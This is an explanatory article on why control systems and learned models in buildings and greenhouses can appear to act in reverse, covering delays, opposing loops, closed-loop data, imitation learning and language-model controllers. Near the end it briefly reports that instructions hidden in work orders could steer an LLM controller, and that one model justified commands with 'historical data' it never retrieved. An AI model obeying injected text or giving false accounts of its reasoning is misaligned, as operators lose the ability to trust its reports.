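A delay postpones the response without changing its shape, so the effect an operator sees now was caused by an earlier command. For example, a heating valve might alternate between 20 minutes open and 20 minutes shut, with a pipe so long that the water takes 20 minutes to reach the coil. The coil is then cold whenever the valve is open and hot whenever it is shut, so the valve appears to work backwards in the log. Shifting the temperature record 20 minutes earlier makes it match the valve record.

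They would match equally well after a shift of 60 minutes, because the pattern repeats every 40. A regular on-off record therefore cannot establish the delay, but an operator can find it by making a single step change by hand and noting when the temperature first reacts. This is also more reliable than searching old records for the best match. In normal operation the controller also reacts to the temperature, so the search may find the controller's reaction time instead of the pipe's delay.

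One machine can have several delays. *Interaction*, a chapter of the textbook *Advanced PID Control* (2006), uses the example of a standard distillation column model in which the same command reaches one measured output after a delay of 1 and the other after a delay of 7. An operator therefore has to align each measurement with the command separately.

In the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, a new setpoint for the water flow took effect within about five minutes. Operators could change the order in which the chillers switched on and off only every few weeks, and judging such a change meant predicting weeks ahead, so the team left that decision out of the agent's control. Delayed effects also complicated the comparison between the agent and the building's ordinary rules, which ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover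 so that the effects of one controller's actions would not be attributed to the other.

Delays and positive zeros are closely related in theory. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) explains that any stable linear plant can be split into one part with a stable inverse and another that contains the delays and the unstable zeros. Real plants often have both. *Nonlinear Control Oriented Boiler Modeling* (Pellegrinetti and Bentsman, 1996) includes an inverse response and time delays in the same boiler model. When a plant has both, the waiting times add up. With a delay of 2, the output of the example plant would not return to its starting value until $t = 4.35$.

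### Controllers that work against each other

Two correct controllers can produce a reversal that neither would produce alone. *Interaction* gives a numerical example that can be pictured as two heated rooms. One unit of heat from heater 1 warms both rooms by 1 °C. Heater 2 is meant for room 2 but is badly placed, so one unit from it warms room 2 by 1 °C and room 1 by 2 °C. A proportional controller with gain $k_2$ adjusts heater 2 to keep room 2 at its setpoint.

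Now an operator turns heater 1 up by one unit to warm room 1. Room 2 gets warmer too, so its controller turns heater 2 down, which takes twice as much heat from room 1 as from room 2. Once everything has settled, the temperature of room 1 has changed by

$$\frac{1 - k_2}{1 + k_2}$$

degrees. If $k_2$ is 3, room 1 ends up 0.5 °C colder. The result is negative whenever $k_2$ is above 1, and waiting longer doesn't help because this is the final state.

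Engineers can detect this by repeating the step with heater 2 held at a constant output. Room 1 then warms by 1 °C, which shows that heater 1 and its wiring are fine. They can also predict the problem from the relative gain, which compares a command's effect when the other loop is off with its effect when the other loop controls perfectly. Here the relative gain is −1. Bernhardsson and Åström warn in *Control System Design* that when the relative gain is negative, switching the other loop on or off has dramatic effects. Swapping the heaters helps in this example, so that room 1's controller uses heater 2 and room 2's controller uses heater 1. More heat from heater 2 then always warms room 1 in the end.

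Reversing the sign of heater 1's command would be a poor fix because it would work only while room 2's controller was active, and a heater at its limit can no longer respond. According to lecture slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, such a loop becomes unstable when another loop stops responding in this way.

Heating and cooling in the same room can also work against each other. UC Davis' *Cold Feedback Identifies Issues with Control System* describes a September complaint that room 51 of the university's Art Building had become much colder over the previous two weeks. The complaint came through TherMOOstat, a tool for reporting uncomfortable rooms. Staff found the hot-water and chilled-water valves both fully open. Because the weather was hot, no hot water was flowing through the system, so only chilled water reached the room. An operator or AI system could not have warmed the room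 by opening the heating valve, because it was already fully open.

The staff suspected that a power failure had returned the chilled-water valve to earlier programming. They reset the controls of both valves remotely, and the temperature returned to normal. This recovery makes a jammed valve or swapped pipes unlikely, but it doesn't confirm the power failure, because a reset would also clear other faults in the controls.

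Elsewhere on campus, UC Davis found a thermostat behind a computer monitor, and heat from the monitor made the thermostat read too high. A cooling system that relies on such a thermostat can make the room too cold even when the system is working as designed.

### Overrides

A lower-level controller can also replace a command, as the building management system could in the chiller plants. The agent's commands also had to stay within 59 limits, some of which depended on values the facility managers chose. Luo and colleagues found that these limits sometimes conflicted so badly that no command was permitted. They then had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary.

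An override can make a working system look reversed. Suppose an AI system shuts a heating valve on a cold night to save energy, and the frost protection opens it fully to keep the water in the coil from freezing. The AI's log shows a shut valve and a room getting warmer. If the AI learns from that log, it may learn to treat shutting the valve as a way to heat the room.

To find opposing loops and overrides, the operator should list every controller that acts on the same variable, including frost protection, local thermostats, manual switches and the building's ordinary rules. The list should show the measurement each controller uses, the actuator it moves and the other controllers it can overrule. The operator can then hold the ordinary controllers constant one at a time and repeat the step. Safety functions should stay on during these tests. The operator can tell whether they have intervened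 by checking their status signals and comparing the command sent with the command executed.

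## Learned models that get the effect of a command backwards

A trained model can get the direction of a command's effect wrong even when the wiring is correct and no other controller interferes. The usual cause is closed-loop data, as in the hotel whose records linked hot rooms with open cooling valves. In a heated building, the records link cold rooms with high heating power, and a model trained only to predict the temperature can be accurate without learning what the heater does.

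### A heater that appears to cool the room

Take a room that, once it has settled, is 5 °C warmer than outdoors for every kilowatt of heating:

$$T = T_{out} + 5u$$

A thermostat sets the heating power $u$, in kilowatts, by the rule

$$u = 4 + 3.8\,(20 - T)$$

Both equations must hold at once, which gives these values for three days:

| Outdoor temperature | Heating power | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
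| 10 °C | 2.1 kW | 20.5 °C |
| 0 °C | 4.0 kW | 20.0 °C |
| −10 °C | 5.9 kW | 19.5 °C |

An engineer who fits a straight line to room temperature against heating power gets a slope of −0.26 °C per kW. The true effect is +5 °C per kW, but the line passes exactly through all three points, so no measure of accuracy would reveal the error. The line is the thermostat's rule solved for temperature, $T = 20 - (u - 4)/3.8$, which has a slope of −1/3.8, or about −0.26.

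The line remains a good forecast while the same thermostat controls the heating, but it fails once an AI system uses it to choose commands. Suppose the system has to raise the room from 19.5 to 20 °C on the −10 °C day. According to the line, 4.0 kW will do this, so the system turns the heating down from 5.9 kW and the room cools to 10 °C.

Leaving out the outdoor temperature looks like the mistake, but adding it does not help. The thermostat makes the power an exact function of the outdoor temperature, $u = 4 - 0.19\,T_{out}$, so the records cannot separate the two. All of these models fit the three days perfectly:

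$$T = T_{out} + 5u \qquad\quad T = 20 + 0.05\,T_{out} \qquad\quad T = 40 - 0.9\,T_{out} - 5u$$

The first model is correct. In the second, the heater has no effect, and in the third, it cools the room as strongly as it really heats it. The fitting program determines which model the engineer gets, and another year of the same kind of records won't rule any of them out.

Heat from the sun and people can make matters worse. If this heat varies and nobody measures it, the outdoor temperature no longer exactly determines the power, and the fit has only one answer. The thermostat still reacts only to the room temperature, so its rule holds every day. The fit therefore gives the line for that rule, which has a slope of −0.26 and puts no weight on the outdoor temperature.

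The engineer breaks the pattern by raising the 20 in the thermostat's rule to 21 on another day at 0 °C, without the extra heat. The heater settles at 4.19 kW and the room at 20.95 °C, so an increase of 0.19 kW came with an increase of 0.95 °C, or 5 °C per kW. Only the first of the three models fits this fourth day. The fit must still include the outdoor temperature, because a line fitted without it has a slope of −0.24 even with the fourth day included.

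Engineers call such deliberate variation "excitation". Without it, they can still determine some properties of a plant from closed-loop data. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a simple process with two unknown parameters. An engineer can find both by setting the input directly, but only one from closed-loop records alone.

### An accurate model that left the cooling off

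Jiang and Dong (2024), in *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control*, tested what happens when such a model is used for control. They simulated a family house in Denver in summer, using the building simulator EnergyPlus. The occupants left between 7 and 10 a.m. and came back between 4 and 8 p.m. The setpoint was 24 °C when they were home and 32 °C when they were out. Every 15 minutes, the controller chose how much 13 °C air to blow into the house.

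The study compared two learned models that predicted the indoor temperature a day ahead. One was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type of neural network for sequences, which could use the inputs in any way that reduced its error. The other, ModNN, had separate parts for the heat from outdoors, from people and appliances, and from the cooling system. Its designers allowed only positive weights on the path from the cooling system to the temperature. Cooling counts as negative heat, so more cooling always lowers the predicted temperature.

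The LSTM was better by the usual measure, with an average error of 0.36 °C against 0.75 °C. Jiang and Dong call this "slightly better", although its error was about half as large.

They then replaced the planned cooling in both models' inputs with either maximum cooling or none, and left everything else unchanged. Whenever a prediction moved the wrong way, they added the difference to a total called the temperature response violation, measured in °C-hours (one degree for one hour). ModNN scored zero, as its construction guarantees. The LSTM scored 38 °C-hours for predicting warmer temperatures with more cooling and 5.4 for predicting cooler ones with less. During training, the LSTM's prediction error fell quickly, but its violation went up and down without ever reaching zero, so someone who watched only the error would have thought training was going well.

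Finally, each model guided a controller that tried to save energy while keeping the house near its setpoint. On an example day, the controller using the LSTM let the temperature exceed its limit by a total of 89 °C-hours, compared with 0.57 for the controller using ModNN. The LSTM predicted that heating would cool the house. Heating was unavailable in summer, so the controller's best option under that prediction was to leave the system off all day.

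An ordinary on-off thermostat scored 14 °C-hours that day. It let the empty house get hot and then needed 4 hours and 45 minutes to cool it, while the ModNN controller started early, so the thermostat is a weak baseline for ModNN. The LSTM's score of 89 is stronger evidence of a problem, because it did far worse than a thermostat with no model. However, these figures come from one simulated day and one trained LSTM.

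### Evidence from real buildings

The same problem appears in models trained on real records. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) used data from UMAR, a flat in a research building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. They trained several kinds of model to predict the temperatures of three rooms over three days, then compared the predictions with heating, cooling or neither in one room. Their LSTM predicted almost the same temperatures in all three cases, and sometimes slightly lower ones with heating than with cooling. Nobody tried these commands in the flat, but heating a room does not make it colder, so those lower predictions were physically wrong.

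A simpler statistical model, which predicts each temperature from earlier ones and the current inputs, also assigned one room a negative coefficient for heating. Di Natale and colleagues suspect that the LSTM had learned the combined behaviour of the flat and its controllers. The flat has windows along its whole east side, so the sun strongly affects its temperature. Several controllers had run it over the years, but they were all meant to keep it comfortable and reacted to the weather in similar ways, so the weather alone was enough to predict the temperature.

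More data of this kind may even make a model worse. Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on between 7 and 300 days of records from a student office in Syracuse, New York, and repeated each training run 30 times. The LSTM's response violations grew as the records got longer. In one example, its forecast was the same whether the input was 4 kW of heating or 4 kW of cooling. Yet its average error in a two-week example was 0.38 °C, slightly lower than the 0.41 °C of a model that responded in the right direction to heating and cooling.

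General forecasting programs that need no training on the building have the same weakness. In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) gave Chronos-2, one such program, 21 days of records from a simulated house with a heat pump. It predicted the next day's temperature very accurately, but its forecast did not change when they raised or lowered the planned temperature of the heating water by 6 °C. A simple linear model given the same records recovered a significant part of the effect, so the records contained some information about it. Longer records of ordinary operation improved Chronos-2's forecasts but not its response to the command.

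*ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) reports an outright reversal, again in simulation. A simple physical model that Wang fitted to ordinary operating records predicted the right direction of a cooling command's effect only 1% of the time in Phoenix. The abstract says this model had the best forecasts, but that result comes from Chicago in the heating season. In Phoenix its forecasts were the worst of those compared, with an error of 1.39 °C against 0.75 °C, so ordinary accuracy checks would have given some warning there. In Chicago they would have given none, although the model's error in predicting the effect of a change was nearly twice that of Wang's method.

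### Testing the response before deployment

The easiest precaution is to repeat Jiang and Dong's test on any model before it controls equipment. An engineer takes a day from the records, keeps the weather, occupancy and starting temperature fixed, and changes only the planned command. If more heating lowers the predicted temperature, the model is unfit to choose commands. The test requires no special data or access to the building.

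A model can pass this test without being useful. The second of the three models for the example room, in which the heater does nothing, has no violations because its forecast never moves the wrong way. Jiang and Dong found a version of ModNN like this. It had no violations, and its average error of 0.6 °C was lower than that of the version they used for control, but its forecast barely changed between no cooling and maximum cooling.

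Amria and colleagues therefore measure the size of the response as well. They run several command plans from the same starting point and compare the predicted differences with the real ones:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sum \Delta\hat{y}\,\Delta y}{\sum (\Delta y)^2}$$

Here $\Delta y$ is the real temperature under one plan minus the average over all plans, and $\Delta\hat{y}$ is the same difference for the predicted temperature. A gain of 1 means the model predicts the right size of response. In the example room, the model without a heater effect has a gain of 0, and the line with the slope of −0.26 has a gain of −0.05.

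The drawback is that someone has to know the real response. A simulator can provide it by rerunning the same day with a different plan, which is impossible in a real building. When Amria and colleagues applied their method to a house in Trondheim that had run under its own controller for 131 days, they could see whether the forecast moved but had no real response to compare it with. With short records, the forecast hardly moved. An operator in this position can make a step change by hand and use the measured response as a rough substitute.

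A poor score does not always lead to poor control. In a separate trial on 17 simulated houses, controllers that used Chronos-2 often did better than those with a linear model, even when they started from records without excitation. Amria and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the controller's own changing commands soon entered the records and supplied the missing variation. The trial also kept every command within 5 °C of the ordinary controller's range, which limits the effect of a wrong model. Jiang and Dong's LSTM could not recover this way, because a cooling system that stays off all day produces no variation to learn from.

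### Fixing the sign in advance

Engineers usually know which way a heater acts, so they can build this into the model. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, split the predicted temperature into two parts, $T = D + E$. A neural network computes $D$ from the sun and the time of day and never receives the heating command. The heating enters only through $E$, which changes from one step to the next by

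$$E_{k+1} = E_k + a\,u_k - b\,(T_k - T_k^{out}) - c\,(T_k - T_k^{neigh})$$

The terms with $b$ and $c$ are the heat that leaks outdoors and into the neighbouring room. One unit of heating then raises the temperature $j$ steps later by

$$(1 - b - c)^{\,j-1}\,a$$

This is positive whenever $a$ and $1 - b - c$ are both positive, whatever the network has learned. Training fits $a$, $b$, $c$ and the network together, so nobody has to work out the physics of each building.

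A weaker method is to leave the model unconstrained and penalise wrong signs during training. In the Swiss flat, Di Natale and colleagues set the penalty so high that it dominated training, but the model still got the sign wrong about as often as without it. The penalty only made the wrong effects smaller. A model can avoid most of such a penalty by responding less to the heating, which doesn't help a controller. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that only built-in constraints reliably removed violations, while an extra training term meant to improve the response mostly made it worse.

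The constraint's effect on accuracy depends on the building and the model. It doubled the error in Jiang and Dong's simulated house and made little difference in the Syracuse office. In the Swiss flat, the constrained models had errors of 1.17 to 1.25 °C over three days, slightly below the LSTM's 1.27 °C. One reason may be that the LSTM overfitted, meaning it learned accidental details of its training data. In the earlier study of a single bedroom, the LSTMs had less than half the constrained models' error on the training data but a larger error on new data.

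An unconstrained model can also pass the test by chance. Jiang and colleagues obtained some LSTMs without any violations after several attempts, and they accept that a model that passes needs no constraint. But the next training run may produce a model that fails, so an operator who retrains monthly has to repeat the test each time.

The constraint guarantees only the direction of the predicted temperature change. Jiang and Dong point out that ModNN might predict a drop of 1 °C when the cooling really produces a drop of 0.5 °C. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *A sensor-driven physics-informed neural network for real-time occupant-centric space heating control* that physical constraints alone do not make a model reliable outside the conditions in its training data.

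The assumed sign also has to be correct. Di Natale and colleagues require that more heating raises the temperature at every later step, which is reasonable for a room. The same rule would be wrong for a plant with an inverse response, such as a boiler drum. A model with a fixed sign also cannot represent a reversed heat pump. Trained on records from a house with the wrong thermostat setting, its best fit would probably be an effect close to zero. An engineer who finds such a value should check the wiring and settings before concluding that the data are at fault.

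### Varying the command on purpose

Excitation gives the model information that ordinary records lack. A single step is enough for the example room because nothing else there changes, but a real building needs more variety. *BuilDyn* (2026), a program that generates training data from simulated buildings, uses heating levels that jump at random times, waves that vary in speed and height, and slow ramps between minimum and maximum.

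Wang's method fixes the sign of the effect, then estimates its size from only one to three days of deliberate variation. It also uses data from periods when the equipment was off, which show how the building's temperature changes on its own. In his simulated tests, the method predicted the direction of the effect correctly 85% of the time in Chicago and 95% in Phoenix. A controller that used it on a simulated heat-pump system reduced discomfort by 33 to 84% and energy use by 4 to 9% compared with the system's ordinary controller.

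Amria and colleagues found that Chronos-2's gain came close to 1 only when they used the full 21 days of records and varied the temperature of the heating water by 24 °C, the most they tried. Larger swings helped more than longer records did. Varying the temperature also made the forecasts of ordinary operation less accurate. The simple linear model had the better gain in most of these tests when it had enough records, so an operator who can tolerate such temperature swings may not need Chronos-2.

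The experiment makes the building less comfortable for the people who live or work there. In the example room, each 0.2 kW eventually changes the temperature by 1 °C. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes excitation as often infeasible in occupied buildings because of discomfort and extra cost, and favours methods that work well without it. The hotel that tested its controller in shadow would have the same difficulty, because guests have no reason to accept a cold room to improve the training data.

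Several methods reduce the amount of deliberate variation needed. An algorithm can choose the most informative commands, within limits on how fast they may change. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* (2026) compares fourteen such methods in simulation. Amria and colleagues instead trained Chronos-2 further on records from 131 other simulated houses where the commands had been deliberately varied. The model then needed much less variation in a new house, but with none, it still predicted too small a response.

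Changes that happen anyway, such as a new setpoint schedule or a night with the heating off, may also help. They are less reliable than a planned test because people tend to change the heating when the weather or the building's use changes, which again makes the effects hard to separate.

### Policies that copy the wrong cue

A policy can also learn a false relationship directly, without a model that predicts the plant, if it is trained by imitation learning, in which it copies the commands of a person or an existing controller. Suppose the records of a skilled heating operator include the temperature of the pipe downstream of the valve. The pipe is warm whenever the valve is open, so a policy can copy the operator almost perfectly by opening the valve when the pipe is warm. If the pipe is cold when the policy starts running on its own, the policy never opens the valve.

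De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings that show the light may learn to brake in response to the light instead of a person in the road. Removing the light from the recordings makes the policy better, even though it then has less information.

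The remedy resembles excitation. Designers must either let the policy act to see which cues mislead it, or ask the expert what to do in situations missing from the recordings. An engineer can also change one input at a time and watch the command. If the valve command changes with the pipe temperature but not with the room temperature, the policy has copied the wrong cue.

### Policies outside their training conditions

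A policy can also fail because it meets conditions that were missing from its training. This happened in the well-documented trial in the Syracuse office, even though the model behind the policy correctly predicted the direction of every effect. Jiang and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning against their constrained model and let it run the office's ventilation, heating and cooling in early 2025. By then the students had moved out, and heat lamps stood in for them.

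The first problem appeared on 11 February, during a pilot test. The system kept cooling the office even though it was below its upper temperature limit. The model had been trained on records from when students were in the room, and the lamps gave off less heat than the students had, so the model predicted temperatures that were too high. Jiang and colleagues retrained the model and the policy on data from the period with lamps and installed the new versions on 7 March.

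Four days later, on the afternoon of 11 March, the policy did the opposite and switched the cooling off when the office was warmer than its limit. In fixing the first problem, the team had removed warm weather from the policy's training data. The new data covered only about a month of winter, and 11 March was much warmer than any day in it. The team kept the same model of the office but retrained the policy on the weather from all their records. The new version, installed on 13 March, held the room close to the limit.

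An operator who saw only the log for that afternoon could easily suspect a sign error. But a sign error would have reversed the cooling on cool days too. Another way to tell them apart is to give the policy the same readings with a February outdoor temperature. If it then calls for cooling, the outdoor temperature is what misleads it. (A policy can also remain fully competent in new conditions and pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.)

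Over the three-month trial, the policy reduced the heating and cooling load by about 31% compared with a standard control sequence. It also cut the average daily temperature violation from 1.04 to 0.07 °C-hours. Such averages can hide an afternoon like that of 11 March. A simple safeguard is to record the range of values each input took in the training data and return control to the ordinary rules when a reading falls outside that range. This would have detected the warm day in March, but not the students' absence unless the number of people in the room was also an input.

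## Language models that operate equipment through software tools

The policy in the Syracuse office learned from that office's records, but a language model usually gets no training on the equipment it runs. Instead, its developer gives it a written description of the equipment, and an ordinary program passes it the latest readings and carries out its commands. This is quick to set up, but one wrong sentence in the description can cause the same fault as a crossed wire.

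### One cycle, step by step

A language model runs only when another program, known as the harness, sends it input, usually on a timer. If a heater sticks on just after a cycle ends, the model can't react until the next one, which may be half an hour away. The model also takes time to answer. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies and found response times of seconds to minutes, too slow for the fastest heating and cooling control loops.

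The harness first writes the sensor readings into the text it sends to the model. A reading given only as "21" doesn't show its unit or when it was measured. If a temperature sensor stopped working seven hours ago and the harness keeps sending its last value, the text shows a steady room temperature. Some harnesses also include text written by other people, such as work orders. Neubauer and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in this text could influence the model's commands, and that few designs guard against this.

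The same text describes each control. For a ventilation unit that warms fresh air with outgoing air, the developer might write that switching the bypass on lets fresh air in unwarmed. If the developer mixes up "on" and "off", a model using the control to warm the office on a cold day will switch the bypass on and let in colder air. This is a sign error in prose, and it is a software bug, like the wrong thermostat setting for a heat pump.

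The model replies with a tool call, and the harness sends the command to the equipment. Unit errors can occur here too. If the tool expects a percentage and the model writes 0.8 for 80%, the heater runs at less than 1% and no error message appears. A reply of "success" may mean only that the message arrived. For example, a smart plug can correctly report that it is on while the heater plugged into it is off at its own switch. To confirm that a command worked, the harness needs a measurement that the command should change, such as the power the heater draws.

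Finally, the harness logs the cycle and saves some of it for the next one, because the model remembers nothing between calls. *SlowLab* (2026), a test of language models in simulated greenhouses, gives the model its six most recent turns in full and a 2,000-character notebook that the model maintains. The model has no access to anything missing from both. If it waters a tomato and doesn't note this, it may water again half an hour later because the soil probe has not yet reacted. A false note does more lasting damage, since the model sees it in every later cycle until someone deletes it.

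### Sol, the tomato plant

Three developers have published accounts of language models running real equipment. Each account covers a single project, and the developer who reported the results also built the system.

One of them is about Sol, Martin DeVido's tomato plant. According to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, a third-party page, the run lasted from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026. Claude checked the plant every 15 to 30 minutes and controlled an exhaust fan and a humidifier in addition to the devices mentioned earlier.

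About a month in, the system crashed. According to the third-party page, the cause was code that kept calling itself (a recursion error) on the Arduino, a small control computer. When Claude came back online, it found every device off and the plant wilting in the dark. It switched on the light, heat mat and fan, watered the plant and saw the leaves recover.

The accounts differ on details. Anthropic's event page places the crash on Day 30 and the third-party page on Day 34. *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support*, which Vedhathiri wrote on Day 38, mentions only a hardware failure. At the end of the run, Claude wrote that it had had 13 minutes to save the plant, but also that the plant had survived 14 hours of darkness. Both could be true if the 13 minutes refer to the rescue. But by then Claude was working from its own summaries, so a record of when each device switched on and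 off would be much better evidence.

Anthropic's page also mentions a "guardian daemon for fail-safe recovery". A daemon is a program that runs in the background. This kind usually monitors a regular signal from the main program and, if the signal stops, either restarts the program or puts the equipment into a safe state. For Sol, the safe state could not be "everything off", because that had made the plant wilt.

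The run shows that a language model can keep a tomato plant alive for 100 days, but there was no second plant on a simple timer for comparison. The claim of no human intervention applies to daily care, so a person may still have repaired the Arduino. DeVido also has a financial interest in the story. Semafor reports that a meme coin with a market value of $1 million funds his work.

### The Parallax office

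In April 2026 the technology company Parallax put Claude in charge of its office air conditioning. Dudley (2026), in *The Air Conditioning Became Sentient. We're Fine With That*, explains that the office has two outdoor units, each connected to three indoor ones. The three indoor units on each outdoor unit must all heat or all cool at the same time, but nothing stops one group from heating while the other cools. Replacing the system would have cost more than £100,000.

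Every 15 minutes, the model receives each room's temperature and carbon dioxide readings, the day's forecast high, the output of the solar panels (as a measure of sunshine), data from presence sensors and the meeting-room calendars. It can set each system to heat, cool, blow air or stay off, and it controls the fans and the fresh-air ventilation. Dudley wrote descriptions of how each control should, in theory, affect each room. The model can correct these using a record of its actions over the past 24 hours and a permanent memory where it can save findings.

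Dudley reports no control fault. The model's log included a note that the fan extracting air from one meeting room was too weak, and Parallax ordered a stronger one. His evidence that the system works is mostly one day when two difficult rooms were comfortable, and he had no energy results yet.

The permanent memory is the part most likely to cause trouble later. One note records that the main office warmed from 21.9 to 22.15 °C in half an hour around midday without heating, "confirming" the effect of strong sun. People and computers could also have supplied that heat, and the change was only a quarter of a degree. The model is drawing conclusions from closed-loop data, as the LSTMs in the previous section did. Parallax then handed the notes to cheaper models to save money, first Claude Haiku and later Gemma 4 on a computer it already owned. A cheaper model may follow a false note without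 noticing that the evidence for it is weak.

Operators can test some of these notes. According to another note, the office cools by 0.8 °C per hour when it is 10 °C warmer than outdoors. If no other heat is coming in, the room equation from the first section gives a time constant of 12.5 hours. The office should then cool by about 0.4 °C per hour when it is 5 °C warmer than outdoors, which an operator can check on a night with the heating off.

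### The tissue-culture laboratory

In March 2026 a hobbyist set up a home laboratory to grow plants from small pieces of tissue. The language model Claude ran every 15 minutes on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and a sensor measured temperature and humidity every 30 seconds. The project's blog describes two faults, neither in the language model.

The first problem appeared before the model controlled any equipment. Claude asked for the last hour of readings and got 497, although one reading every 30 seconds should give about 120. *The Agent Goes Autonomous* traces this to a single character. The database stored each time with a "T" between the date and the hour, but the cutoff in the query had a space there. The database compared the two as text, in which "T" comes after a space, so every reading from the same date as the cutoff counted as later than it.

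The "one-hour trend" therefore covered about four hours. If the room had warmed by 1 °C in that time, a model relying on the label would have overestimated the rate of warming fourfold. The bug caused no crash or visible error, and Claude reduced the 497 readings to the first and last values and continued. The developer found the bug by comparing the number of readings with what he expected, and fixed it by changing one line.

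The same post reports 61 cycles without an incorrect decision. The model only had to mark each cycle as normal or give a warning, and the warnings depended on the current humidity, so the faulty trend probably did not affect them. It might have mattered if a heater had been connected.

The developer then connected a radiator through a smart plug but did not let Claude switch it, because he considered a 15-minute cycle too slow for a heater. *Closing the Loop* describes a thermostat program that checks the temperature every 30 seconds and switches the heater on below 22.6 °C and off above 23.0 °C. Claude has supervisory control in a slower outer loop, where it reviews the thermostat's log every 15 minutes and can change these settings or disable the thermostat.

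The thermostat also follows a fail-to-cold rule, turning the heater off if anything goes wrong. The developer reasoned that the cultures would survive a cold room but not an overheated one. The rule applies when a reading is more than five minutes old, the sensor's server doesn't respond, the settings file is unreadable or the thermostat program crashes. He also listed an unreachable plug, but software can't switch off a plug it can't reach, so that protection has to be built into the plug or the heater.

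The rule took effect within minutes. The thermostat kept the heater off because its latest reading, 18.1 °C, was 24,605 seconds (almost seven hours) old. A separate display in the room showed 20.8 °C, which was still below the limit of 22.6 °C, so the room did need heat. The blog's claim that the old reading would have switched the heater on needlessly is therefore not quite right. The danger was that the heater would never have switched off again with the reading stuck at 18.1 °C.

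To find the cause, the developer checked the small circuit board that reads the sensor. The board answered over the network but sent no readings. After a restart, it reconnected and reported every 30 seconds that it could not read the sensor, which narrowed the fault to the sensor or its wires. He pushed the wires back into place and the readings returned. An automatic restart program would have kept restarting the board without fixing the loose wire.

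Claude also reported the old reading and called the thermostat's reaction correct. The blog presents this as a second, independent judgement, but Claude's job was to review the thermostat's log, so it may have repeated what it read there.

### Controlled studies

Few studies have tested language models on real equipment. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 15 concern control, and 12 of those used only simulation. The main field evidence comes from an office where a language model chose the setpoints during two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. Energy use fell by 47.9%, and *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports that dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3% compared with the baseline. Results from one office are not enough to show how much energy other buildings would save.

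More information does not always help the model. *ThermoLLM* notes that thermal images of the office brought no significant improvement. In another study it cites, a model given both an expert's examples and the operating history did worse than one given only the history.

*Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4o ran a small real greenhouse in Norway. The greenhouse measured 50 by 50 by 60 cm and had a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. GPT-4o had to follow a changing target temperature by setting the heater's output and switching the fan on or off. One version had only the prompt, another could search a database of earlier runs, and others could try out commands on a prediction model first.

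All versions followed the target. The database and an LSTM predictor gave the smallest errors, but a version with no tools did almost as well, so the tools mainly changed the style of control. When told to use the fan as little as possible, all versions used it less. Those with predictors then followed falling targets less closely, because the fan was the main way to cool the greenhouse.

In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) tested a longer task, a simulated wheat season of 241 days. Each day, one copy of GPT-5.6 Luna summarised the state of the crop, a second chose an action such as watering or fertilising, and a third checked the amount. An ordinary program then checked that the action was valid before it took effect, and a fourth copy reviewed the result. The program could block an impossible amount of fertiliser, but it could not stop the wrong fertiliser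 from being applied in a permitted amount.

The comparison was a policy trained by reinforcement learning:

| | Language models | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, training conditions | 4,152 kg/ha | 5,976 kg/ha |
| Irrigation, training conditions | 21 cm | 141 cm |
| Yield, new weather, site and soil | 6,519 kg/ha | 110 kg/ha |
| Irrigation, new weather, site and soil | 28.5 cm | 113 cm |

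The abstract describes the results in the training conditions as comparable, although the language models harvested about 30% less than the trained policy. They far outperformed it in the new conditions, but it was a weak baseline. It had trained for less than three hours on one year of weather at one site, so its failure elsewhere is not surprising. Each environment also covered only one simulated season.

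Kaushik and colleagues note that many language-model systems for robots depend on human demonstrations or separately trained control policies. If a robot that uses such a policy moves the wrong way, the investigator has to check the policy as well as the language model's request.

### Stated reasons as evidence

Unlike a PID controller's log, a language model's log contains sentences that explain each command. An investigator can use these explanations to form a hypothesis, because they mention a reading or a rule to check first. But the model generates them the same way as the rest of its answer, and they can be false.

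Rasheed and colleagues asked a language model to bring a greenhouse from 28.4 °C to 31 °C, using the records of an earlier run as a guide. The model looked up when that run began and ended, but the second query, for the temperatures and commands, never ran. The model still set the heater to 75%, switched the fan on and cited "historical data" as its reason. The fan worked against the heater by drawing in air at 22.6 °C. The list of queries exposed the problem. The researchers suggest blocking any command unless the model has retrieved at least one row of data for it.

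Another run, which the researchers present as a success, contains a less obvious error. The target was 30 °C, and the predictor gave 30.08 °C for full heating and 28.93 °C for 80%. The model chose 80%. Its explanation in the log is that 80% came closest to the target, which is wrong. It also warned that full heating might overshoot, and the predicted overshoot was 0.08 °C. Rasheed and colleagues shortened these logs for publication, so the false sentence may be theirs. Either way, a reader can find the error only by comparing the explanation with the numbers.

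A model's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is correct. Neubauer and colleagues cite one that labelled faults in air-handling units almost perfectly but could still get their causes wrong.

An investigator should check each stated reason against the rest of the log. If the stated reason for heating is that the room was at 18 °C, the log should show where that number came from and when the sensor measured it. The investigator should then compare the command in the explanation with the command in the tool call and with what the actuator did, before judging whether the reasoning was sound.

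Diagnosing faults in these systems requires a complete log. One tissue-culture laboratory at first saved only the model's final answer in each cycle. The developer then switched to recording every tool call with its input and output, which took about 37 kilobytes per cycle.

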